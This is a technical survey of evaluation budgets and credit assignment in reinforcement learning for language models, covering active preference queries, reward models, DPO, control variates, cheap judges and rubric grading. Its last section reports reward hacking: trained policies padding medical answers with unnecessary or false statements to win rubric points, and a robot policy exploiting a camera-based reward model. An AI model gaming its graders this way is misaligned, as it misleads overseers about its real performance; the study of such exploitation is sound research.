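Defenders of these methods can reply that training does not need a correct ranking of the steps. Zhang makes the related point that subtracting a baseline that depends on the situation, but not on the chosen action, can change which steps score highest without changing the average gradient. A signal could therefore fail the audit's ranking test and still train the policy correctly.

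This argument does not fully cover the methods that multiply the advantage. Their weights depend on the tokens the policy chose, and sometimes on everything that followed, so they can change the average gradient. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimises a weighted objective instead of the original one. Zhu and colleagues argue more modestly that the grader's verdicts determine the sign and total amount of credit, and that the probability shifts are used only to estimate where it belongs. A wrong estimate then distributes the credit badly but does not turn a failure into a success.

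The defence therefore rests on training results, which need controls that isolate the effect of the weights. The best examples so far are CoRT's comparison with matched GRPO and the inverted-weight test by Khandoga and colleagues. Zhang tried to isolate the effect of hindsight by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the outcome either visible or hidden during scoring. On 128 test tasks, the version with hindsight solved two more than the version without it after three updates, and two fewer after six. The experiment was too short to contradict HCAPO's much larger gains, and it had too little signal, since only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight run had mixed rewards.

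Probability shifts need to be more accurate when a trainer uses them to decide where to branch, because each badly chosen step wastes evaluations. Zhang tested this on 30 failed rollouts, using the hindsight score to choose one of four steps in each and a first set of endings to choose an alternative action at that step. In a second set of endings, the alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action. Choosing the step at random and then picking the alternative in the same way did almost as well. The hindsight score's lead was 3.3 points, with a range from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from testing several alternatives and keeping the best, which requires evaluations.

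## How can a few human ratings train a policy?

Policy-only credit assignment adds no evaluations, but each rollout still needs its original score. When a person supplies the score, even one evaluation per rollout is usually more than a developer can afford. The developer then needs a way to choose which outputs to show a person, and a way to use each answer to score many rollouts.

### When a rating is worth buying

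Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, study the first decision in a simple form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for every action. In active reinforcement learning, it sees a reward only if it pays a query cost $c$. Its aim is to maximise

$$\sum_t \left(R_t - c\,Q_t\right),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays at step $t$ and 0 if it does not. Rewards that the agent never sees still count towards the total.

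The value of a query depends on what the agent would do with the answer. Suppose the agent has a reliable option worth 0.6 per use and a new option that is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. Without a rating, it should stay with the reliable option. A rating that reveals the new option's value lets the agent choose the better of the two, which yields 0.75 per use on average, a gain of 0.15. If the query subtracts 3 from the agent's total reward, the gain makes up for that after 20 uses. If the new option could be worth at most 0.5, the rating would be worthless however uncertain the agent was, because no answer would change its choice.

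*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small environments. In Late Fork, the agent has only one available action in each state until the end, where it chooses between two. It should request ratings only at this fork, since it will collect the earlier rewards whatever it does. In Early Fork, the agent first chooses between two separate paths. Every reward along each path affects which path is better, so all of them are worth querying.

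Krueger and colleagues show that, when the agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options, the best strategy is to buy ratings for a while and then stop for good. If a rating is not worth buying now, the agent will know no more at the next step and will have less time left to use the answer. The difficulty is deciding when to stop. A single rating rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values ratings one at a time stops too early. Their rule instead estimates how many ratings in a row, $\hat m$, it would take to change the agent's mind, and keeps buying while

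$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times \text{expected loss from committing now},$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to pay.

Standard exploration methods do not help, because many of them plan as if a guess about the rewards were correct, and an agent that treats its guess as correct has no reason to query the rewards. Schulze and Evans therefore built a planner that simulates possible futures, including how the agent could use the answers to its queries. On 25 random environments with five states and three actions, the planner earned 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each action the first few times it comes up. On their largest Early Fork task, however, the simple rule earned 42.9 and the planner 32.9, because the planner could not simulate enough possible futures.

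A language model faces far more situations than these environments contain, and it almost never produces the same long response twice. A rating of one response is therefore useful later only if it can be generalized to similar responses.

### A reward model as reusable judgement

The usual solution is to collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use that model to score as many rollouts as training needs.

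To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$ and that the probability of a rater preferring response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. As Lambert points out, only differences in score matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

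The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward $r$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected comparisons. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, but 1.31 when it scores the chosen response 1 point below, and the correction is larger.

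Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It starts from a common training objective, which maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a reward $r$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. This term cancels in a comparison, so the trainer can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimise

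$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

DPO saves the developer from training and running a separate reward model, but the policy learns only from pairs that someone has compared. A reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, which matters more as human labels become scarcer.

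### Sixty-four comparisons per cycle

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a training method built around this advantage. The method trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updates both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. One cycle works as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the trainer selects two responses and buys one comparison.
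2. The trainer updates the reward model on the 64 answers.
3. The reward model scores all 16 responses to each prompt. The trainer computes a policy update from the pair that was compared and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, for which the trainer buys no comparisons. The reward model picks the best and worst responses, and the second best and second worst, and the trainer adds these pairs to the update.

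A cycle therefore generates 2,048 responses and requires at least as many scores from the reward model, but only 64 human judgments. Raters see 128 of the responses, or about 6%.

For a response $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the policy gradient has the multiplier

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $Y$ wins. The trainer uses each pair in both orders. If the better response has an 80% chance of winning, the multipliers without $\epsilon$ are +0.3 and −0.3. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is what Asghari and colleagues call the affirmative nudge. At 0.05, it would change the multipliers to +0.35 and −0.25. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters.

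Without the nudge, online training improved for a time and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works. Adding a constant to every multiplier can change the direction of the update here because the trainer selects many of these pairs by their scores. With ordinary samples, it would leave the average gradient unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does.

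The method also measures how uncertain the reward model is. It adds 100 small networks to the shared language model, which increase the parameter count by well under 5%. Each network makes its own prediction by combining a fixed random part with a trained part, so the predictions tend to agree where the comparison data determine the reward well and to differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the trainer considers all 120 pairs of responses and requests a comparison of the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

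Choosing the pair with the highest variance is different from choosing the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a rating would show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

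### How much the 20,000 labels show

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. At $1 to $10 per comparison, this would save about $180,000 to $1.8 million. The cost of generating responses does not seem to cancel the saving. The method generates 2,048 responses for every 64 comparisons, or 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons. Judging from its description, the offline method generates about 800,000 for 200,000 comparisons, half for the raters and half for training the policy.

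However, no people took part in the experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to pick the preferred response at random. The same simulator provided the training ratings and judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts. Its ratings followed exactly the formula that the method assumes. Real raters may differ from one another or change their standards, which could reduce the gain.

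The offline baseline is also weak because all its comparisons involve responses from the initial policy. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, rather than from choosing the pairs well. The reward model also helped. The best version that Asghari and colleagues could build without one did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

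They also project that one million labels would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure, they fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's results and extended both curves far beyond the data, which covered 200,000 training prompts. A small error in either curve's slope would change the projected gain considerably.

Simulated raters also answer at once. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 313 cycles. With 64 human raters on call, each taking five minutes per comparison, the total wait would be about 26 hours. If each batch took a day to come back, the wait would be more than ten months. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) address this delay in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by collecting a larger batch of rollout pairs, selecting an informative subset and having people compare them in parallel. They prove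 that the method's total loss relative to the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. In their experiments, it performed comparably to the version that requests comparisons every round but needed far fewer of them.

### Which pairs to compare

Statisticians treat choosing which responses to compare as an experimental design problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the difference between two responses' scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the choice of rater also matters, and describes models that give each rater a consistency parameter. If this parameter multiplies the score difference, a rater with twice the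 consistency provides four times as much information about a close pair and would be worth up to four times the pay.

To be useful, a rater's answer must bear on the policy's choices as well as reduce uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example in which response A is worth 1 and responses B and C are worth 0. A method that favours uncertain responses may find B and C uncertain relative to A, and so ask a rater to compare B with C. The answer gives no information about A. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, an existing method of this kind can remain stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Always comparing against a fixed reference policy can also fail, because a poor reference loses nearly every time and the answers reveal little.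 They recommend comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

Another approach tracks the kinds of comparison raters have already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each pair by the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. They add a bonus to DPO that is larger for differences that past comparisons have rarely covered. In a simple case where all the differences point in the same direction, the bonus falls to a tenth of its initial size after 99 comparisons. The method consistently beat the earlier exploration methods they tested.

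*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a rule chose two of them, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers then used each set of comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's gains are averaged over four benchmarks.

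| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Actual best against actual worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
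| A large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training the policy on the most uncertain pairs worked worse than training it on random ones, while pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked much better. The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these large-gap pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear difference in quality is a less noisy signal than a choice between two good answers.

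This is compatible with Google DeepMind's success with uncertain pairs. DPO trains the policy on the same pairs that the rater compared, so each pair has to be useful both for learning the rater's preferences and for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues separate these purposes. They collect comparisons of uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy mostly on the pairs that the reward model scores furthest apart.

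The last row of the table provides a baseline for judging whether any label is worth collecting. Its rule, which assumes that the large model's answer is better, requires no judgments, yet it gave the highest policy average. Much of that result comes from one benchmark, and the same data produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Still, a developer with common tasks should try such a rule before paying raters.

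Other trials found little benefit from selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one active method in online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap according to the policy's own probabilities. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each cycle about 20 times slower. The extra time would matter little if labels took days to arrive, but there would still be hardly any gain. The exception was a 2-billion-parameter model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs, a loss that selection largely prevented.

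The studies may disagree because their responses came from different sources. Thirty models produce answers that vary widely in quality, so a rule can find pairs with large gaps in quality. One policy's answers to the same prompt are more alike, and Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative enough. Asghari and colleagues also use a single policy, but they use a separate model of uncertainty to choose from 16 responses. All three studies used language models or reward models as raters, so none shows how the rules perform with human raters.

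Researchers are also studying selection beyond preference pairs. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selection to tasks with verifiable rewards, where the trainer obtains labels for only some items during online training.

### Why the reward model needs new comparisons

A reward model learns from the responses that raters saw, but training the policy changes the responses that the reward model has to score. Suppose the early responses were 50 to 200 words long and raters preferred the longer ones. The reward model may give its highest score to a 2,000-word response, although raters never compared any that long. Training would then exploit this error by pushing the policy towards such responses.

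More comparisons of the early responses would not necessarily fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, its best fit depends on which responses it is trained on. As the policy changes, the best fit for the old responses is no longer the best fit for the new ones. Even unlimited data from the initial policy might therefore not lead to the best final policy.

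The remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a much larger reward model simulated human preferences on 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model and then the policy. The reward models became more accurate each round, although most methods gained little after the third round. A small mismatch between the learned reward and the simulated human reward remained after the fourth.

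Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample. This takes more computing time but no additional labels. Old comparisons, unlike stored reward-model scores, stay valid because they record which of two particular responses a rater preferred. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also safer than continuing from the latest version, which often could not recover from earlier mistakes.

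The best interval for refreshing the reward model depends on how fast the policy changes and how much computation retraining takes. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that retrains both models from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. Shorter intervals give better results, but in this version each refresh requires another full round of training. Their online method instead adjusts the existing models in small steps, so it can refresh the reward model after every 64 comparisons.

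### One rating per task

A deployed assistant may get only one rating per task, because the user looks at the result and moves on. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) study how a small model can keep learning under this limit. They built a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, in which an agent works with files and tools. After each task, a simulated user with a hidden rubric returns one score and a written comment.

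Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, saves a copy of the workspace before the agent starts. After the user has responded, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies, which it can do when it would otherwise be idle. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, and writes a rubric. It scores each new attempt three times against the rubric, and the median becomes the reward. The trainer uses the seven new attempts for a GRPO-style update. It leaves out the user's score because the frozen copy tends to give higher scores, and mixing the two would distort the group average.

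Each task therefore needs one evaluation by the user and seven by the model, and the model's seven take 21 scoring calls. The table compares this method, used on a small Gemma 4 model, with one that learns only from the original attempt. Scores are out of 100, and each stream has a separate set of 200 unseen tasks.

| | Research: gain during use | Research: unseen tasks | Office: gain during use | Office: unseen tasks |
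|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| Learning from one attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

On the research tasks, the method also beat single-attempt learning that received extra updates to match the method's training compute, so its advantage seems to come from the additional attempts and not just from more training on the first one.

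Tan, Li and colleagues derive a condition for when extra attempts help. Let $G$ be the amount by which the best of the attempts is expected to beat a single one, and let $\epsilon_r$ be the largest error in the self-assigned scores, after removing any error that all attempts share. Picking the attempt with the highest self-assigned score is certain to be better on average than making only one if

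$$G > 2\epsilon_r.$$

If the best of seven attempts is expected to be 0.3 better than a single one, the errors must stay below 0.15. A scorer that overrates every attempt by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking does not change. This condition applies to choosing one attempt, but a related result shows that small errors also keep the policy update close to the one that true scores would give.

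The user's rating made the self-assigned scores more useful. The trained agent did worse when the model wrote the rubric from the task description alone. But in a short test of 20 training steps, the method beat this version even when 80% of the user feedback it received was misleading. The method's rubric also draws on the task and the files from the first attempt, so the gain over the version without feedback cannot come from the user's judgment alone. In the main runs, the simulated users rated every task, which real users rarely do. The method still improved on the untrained model when half of the feedback was missing.

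## Are many cheap evaluations better than a few accurate ones?

Many cheap evaluations are better than a few accurate ones when the cheap grader's errors are random, because such errors largely cancel over many rollouts. Errors that favour one kind of response remain, and training can increase them by making that kind of response more common. The number of mistakes a grader makes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

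### Random and systematic error

Suppose a language model scores each program in the Fibonacci task. If it sometimes gives program C slightly too many points and sometimes slightly too few, the average of many readings comes close to the right score. Suppose instead that the grader saves time by running only the first test, fib(0). Program C passes that test, so it scores 1 no matter how many times the trainer runs it.

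Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse both kinds of error for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. They first assume that each observed reward is the true reward plus independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The noise then leaves the average gradient unchanged and adds at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

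to its variance. $K$ is the number of rollouts, $H$ the number of steps in each, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. $W^2$ measures how strongly single actions can affect the gradient. Doubling the number of rollouts halves the added variance.

If a developer pays $c$ to score each rollout, a budget $B$ covers $B/c$ rollouts, and the bound becomes proportional to $c\,\sigma^2(c)$. The best price minimises this product. Averaging two independent ratings of the same rollout doubles the price and halves the noise variance, so the product stays the same. The most accurate scores available are best if doubling the price cuts the variance by more than half, and the cheapest are best if it cuts the variance by less than half or if some noise remains at any price.

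For systematic error, Timor and colleagues show that the average gradient becomes

$$\nabla J(\theta) + \nabla B(\theta),$$

where $B(\theta)$ now stands for the grader's total error on an average rollout. More rollouts do not remove the second term. However, a grader that adds 0.1 to every score has a constant error, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The harmful errors are those that the policy can increase by changing its behaviour, for example by writing longer answers.

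The same reasoning applies to a pass/fail grader that makes mistakes at fixed rates. If it passes a fraction $f$ of wrong responses and fails a fraction $m$ of correct ones, regardless of their other features, a response with true score $R$ gets an average score of $f + (1-f-m)R$. With $f$ at 0.1 and $m$ at 0.2, the average gradient shrinks to 70% of its size but keeps its direction.

### What $100 buys

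Suppose a developer has $100 to estimate the policy's average reward on a pass/fail task. The policy succeeds half the time, so the variance of a single true score is 0.25. Each rollout costs $0.10 to generate. An exact grader costs $1 per score. A cheap one costs $0.01 per score but adds random noise with a variance of 0.25.

| Grading | Price per graded rollout | Rollouts for $100 | Variance of the estimate |
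|---|---|---|---|
| One exact score | $1.10 | 91 | 0.00275 |
| One cheap score | $0.11 | 909 | 0.00055 |
| Average of three cheap scores | $0.13 | 769 | 0.00043 |

The cheap grader reduces the variance by a factor of five. Three cheap scores per rollout reduce it further, because generating a rollout costs ten times as much as scoring it. This works only if the three errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same model scores the same text three times.

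A systematic error of $b$ adds $b^2$ to the expected squared error of the estimate. The advantage of a single cheap score disappears when $b^2$ reaches 0.0022, which happens when $b$ is about 0.047. A grader that overstates the pass rate by five percentage points is therefore worse than the exact one, despite scoring ten times as many rollouts. With a budget of $10,000, an error of 0.0047 would be enough to cancel the advantage, because the variances shrink as the budget grows but $b^2$ does not.

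The exact grader is also the better choice when rollouts are expensive. The two graders give equal variance when a rollout costs $0.98. At $5 per rollout, the exact grader's variance is 0.015 and the cheap grader's is 0.025, because the money saved on grading covers only three more rollouts.

In training, by contrast, a constant overstatement would do no harm.

### Correcting cheap scores with a few accurate ones

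A developer can also combine the two graders. Both score a small set of $n$ rollouts, giving accurate scores $Y_i$ and cheap scores $Z_i$. The cheap grader alone scores $N$ further rollouts, giving $Z'_j$. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + k\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\right).$$

Statisticians call the cheap score a control variate. If the cheap scores average lower on the small set than on the large one, the small set probably contains unusually poor rollouts, so the formula raises the estimate. Any systematic error in the cheap scores appears in both averages and cancels. When $N$ is very large, the best value of $k$ is the covariance of $Y$ and $Z$ divided by the variance of $Z$. The variance of the estimate is then $(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores.

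In the $100 example, suppose the cheap and exact scores have a correlation of 0.9 and equal variances. The developer could spend $55.50 on 50 rollouts with both scores and the rest on about 404 rollouts with only the cheap score. The estimate would have no systematic error, and its variance would be 0.00145, about half the variance from exact grading alone. The noisier grader in the table has a correlation of only 0.71 with the exact one, so even the best split of the budget gives a variance of 0.0024, only slightly better than exact grading alone.

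*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robot control, with contributions to the gradient in place of $Y$ and $Z$. The target environment provides the data that are hard to collect, and a rough simulator provides the rest. For each target rollout, the trainer starts the simulator in the same state and samples actions so that the two rollouts stay correlated. It then runs many more rollouts in the simulator alone. Under standard assumptions, training converges to a locally optimal policy for the target environment, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

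They ran each setting 20 times on simulated tasks. When the simulator was at most moderately inaccurate and its data did no harm, only theirs, of the methods tested, consistently and significantly beat training on target data alone. Methods that relied more heavily on the simulator sometimes did better, but they failed far more badly when it was misleading. The control variate remained effective even when the simulator's reward was the negative of the real one, because a score that is always wrong in the same way still carries information, and $k$ becomes negative to use it.

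Language models may suit this method better in one respect, because a cheap grader and an expensive one can score the same response, so the trainer doesn't need matching rollouts. Meng and colleagues use the same principle to correct predicted credits.

### Small judges

Developers can also use an expensive judge to train a cheaper one. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that writes research reports. Scoring one report against its full rubric with a large language model would have taken dozens of calls. StepFun therefore had a strong model score a collection of reports and explain its scores. It then trained a separate judge, first to imitate those scores and explanations, and then through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

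StepFun also simplified the judge's verdicts. At first, the judge could mark a criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, but strong models and human experts agreed less often on "partially". The reward now counts partial satisfaction of a desirable criterion as failure, and a partial fault as a full one. With 20 equally weighted desirable criteria, a report that partly meets all of them would have scored 0.5 under the old rule but scores 0 under the new one. A report that fully meets ten and misses the rest scores 0.5 under both.

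The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by Kwai's KwaiKAT team, describes a judge that checks a coding agent's working habits, such as whether it reruns the relevant tests after a fix. Human annotators marked violations in past rollouts. In training, the judge's reward was the share of these violations that it found, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each false report. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, a judge that found three of four violations and made one false report would score 0.55. Without the penalty, a judge could earn the maximum reward by reporting every possible violation.

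Some judges are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two of them with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a response and a criterion. One classifier, Jev, judged all the pairs for 6.3 cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Each classifier was compared with the language models 27 times. Jev was significantly less accurate in four of these comparisons, and the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, in five.

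But adding a second judge helped little, because the judges made the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always err together. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, while independent errors would have produced about 50%.

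Rao and Callison-Burch also tested cascades, which use the classifier's verdict when its confidence is high and a language model's verdict otherwise. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even though they set its threshold using the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters. Either way, a larger language model may be a poor choice as the accurate grader in a control variate, because it would not correct the errors it shares with the cheap grader.

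### Checking only the informative criteria

A rubric grader that uses a separate call for each criterion can also save money by skipping some criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. If the score is a simple total of points, those criteria don't affect the differences between responses.

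Their method uses item response theory, which testing organisations use to choose exam questions. Each response has a quality $z$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

$$P = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the prompt and the criterion's text. The trainer estimates each response's quality from its verdicts and uses that estimate as the reward. The information that one verdict gives about quality is

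$$I(z) = a^2\,\frac{\phi\big(a(z-b)\big)^2}{P(1-P)},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. With $a$ at 1, a criterion that a response has a 50% chance of meeting gives 0.64 units of information, and one with a 98% chance gives about 0.12.

After each criterion, the trainer updates its estimates of the eight responses' quality and next picks the criterion that gives the most total information about the responses. Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the share of available rubric points that the trained policies earned, averaged over four datasets.

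| Reward | Criteria judged | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Points total (ordinary GRPO) | all | 73.8% |
| Points total (ordinary GRPO) | random half | 71.4% |
| Estimated quality | all | 75.2% |
| Estimated quality | 80%, chosen for information | 74.9% |
| Estimated quality | half, chosen for information | 73.9% |
| Estimated quality | random half | 73.2% |

On the medical and science datasets, judging half the criteria cut requests by 49% and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%. The resulting policy matched ordinary GRPO with full judging but lost most of the gain from the new reward. Each result comes from one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The model also assumes that all criteria measure the same underlying quality, which would be a poor fit for a rubric that asks for both detail and brevity.

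### Grading code without running it

Dockerless, a grader by Zeng and colleagues that explores the repository, saves set-up work instead of grading time. It reads the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch that is known to work, and it bases its questions about the repository on the issue and the reference patch. The final score is the probability that the model gives to the verdict "correct".

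Training the grader still requires real tests. Zeng and colleagues took about 3,700 issues with test results, had a stronger model examine candidate patches, and kept only the examinations whose verdicts matched the tests. Producing those test results required executable environments, but the trained grader can work on other repositories without them.

Zeng and colleagues measure a grader's accuracy by how often it scores a correct patch above an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. Dockerless reached 81.0%, compared with 66.7% for DeepSWE Verifier, the best earlier open grader. One patch passed the tests but fixed the colour of a chart label in a different style from the reference. DeepSWE Verifier scored it 0.035, and Dockerless scored it 0.996. The search for evidence accounts for only a small part of Dockerless's advantage, since it still reached 78.3% without it.

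They then trained the same coding agent with each reward. The table shows the percentage of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified and two related test sets.

| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise how close Dockerless comes to real tests, but the first row shows that even real tests improved the agent by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Dockerless achieved most of that gain on the first two sets and none on the third. The less accurate grader achieved no gain on any set. In the run with real tests, the agent also worked in a fully installed environment, so the grader may not explain the whole difference.

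### How training exploits a grader

A systematic error that looks small before training can become large because the policy learns to produce the responses that trigger it. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with rubrics for medical questions. A 7-billion-parameter policy earned points for each required item its answer covered. Coverage soon levelled off, but the answers kept getting longer and contained more unnecessary or false statements. A separate judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time.

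A more accurate judge of the same criteria would not have prevented this. About 90% of the rubric items in the training data checked whether something was present, and fewer than 9% checked whether something was absent, so an extra sentence could earn points but would rarely lose any.

Ryu and colleagues add a measure of precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each rubric item has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. Four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward combines precision $P$ with coverage $C$:

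$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, a long answer with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 0.45, while a shorter one with 80% coverage and 75% precision scores 0.77. Training with this reward kept coverage about the same and raised the preference rate to 68.0%. On HealthBench, the preference rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Each evaluation takes more work because the grader must also split the answer into sentences, match them to the rubric and check their facts.

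A policy can exploit a grader even while its real performance improves. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

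Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because it scored successes above failures 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. These failures made up about 17% of all failures at the start, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Both outcomes become more common because, in the formula behind DPO, the best policy weights each rollout's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that 17% of rollouts succeed with a reward of 0.6, 14% open the wrong drawer with a reward of 0.55, and 69% fail in other ways with a reward of 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the shares become 31%, 23% and 46%. Wrong-drawer failures increase because they score far above the other failures, even though they score below successes.

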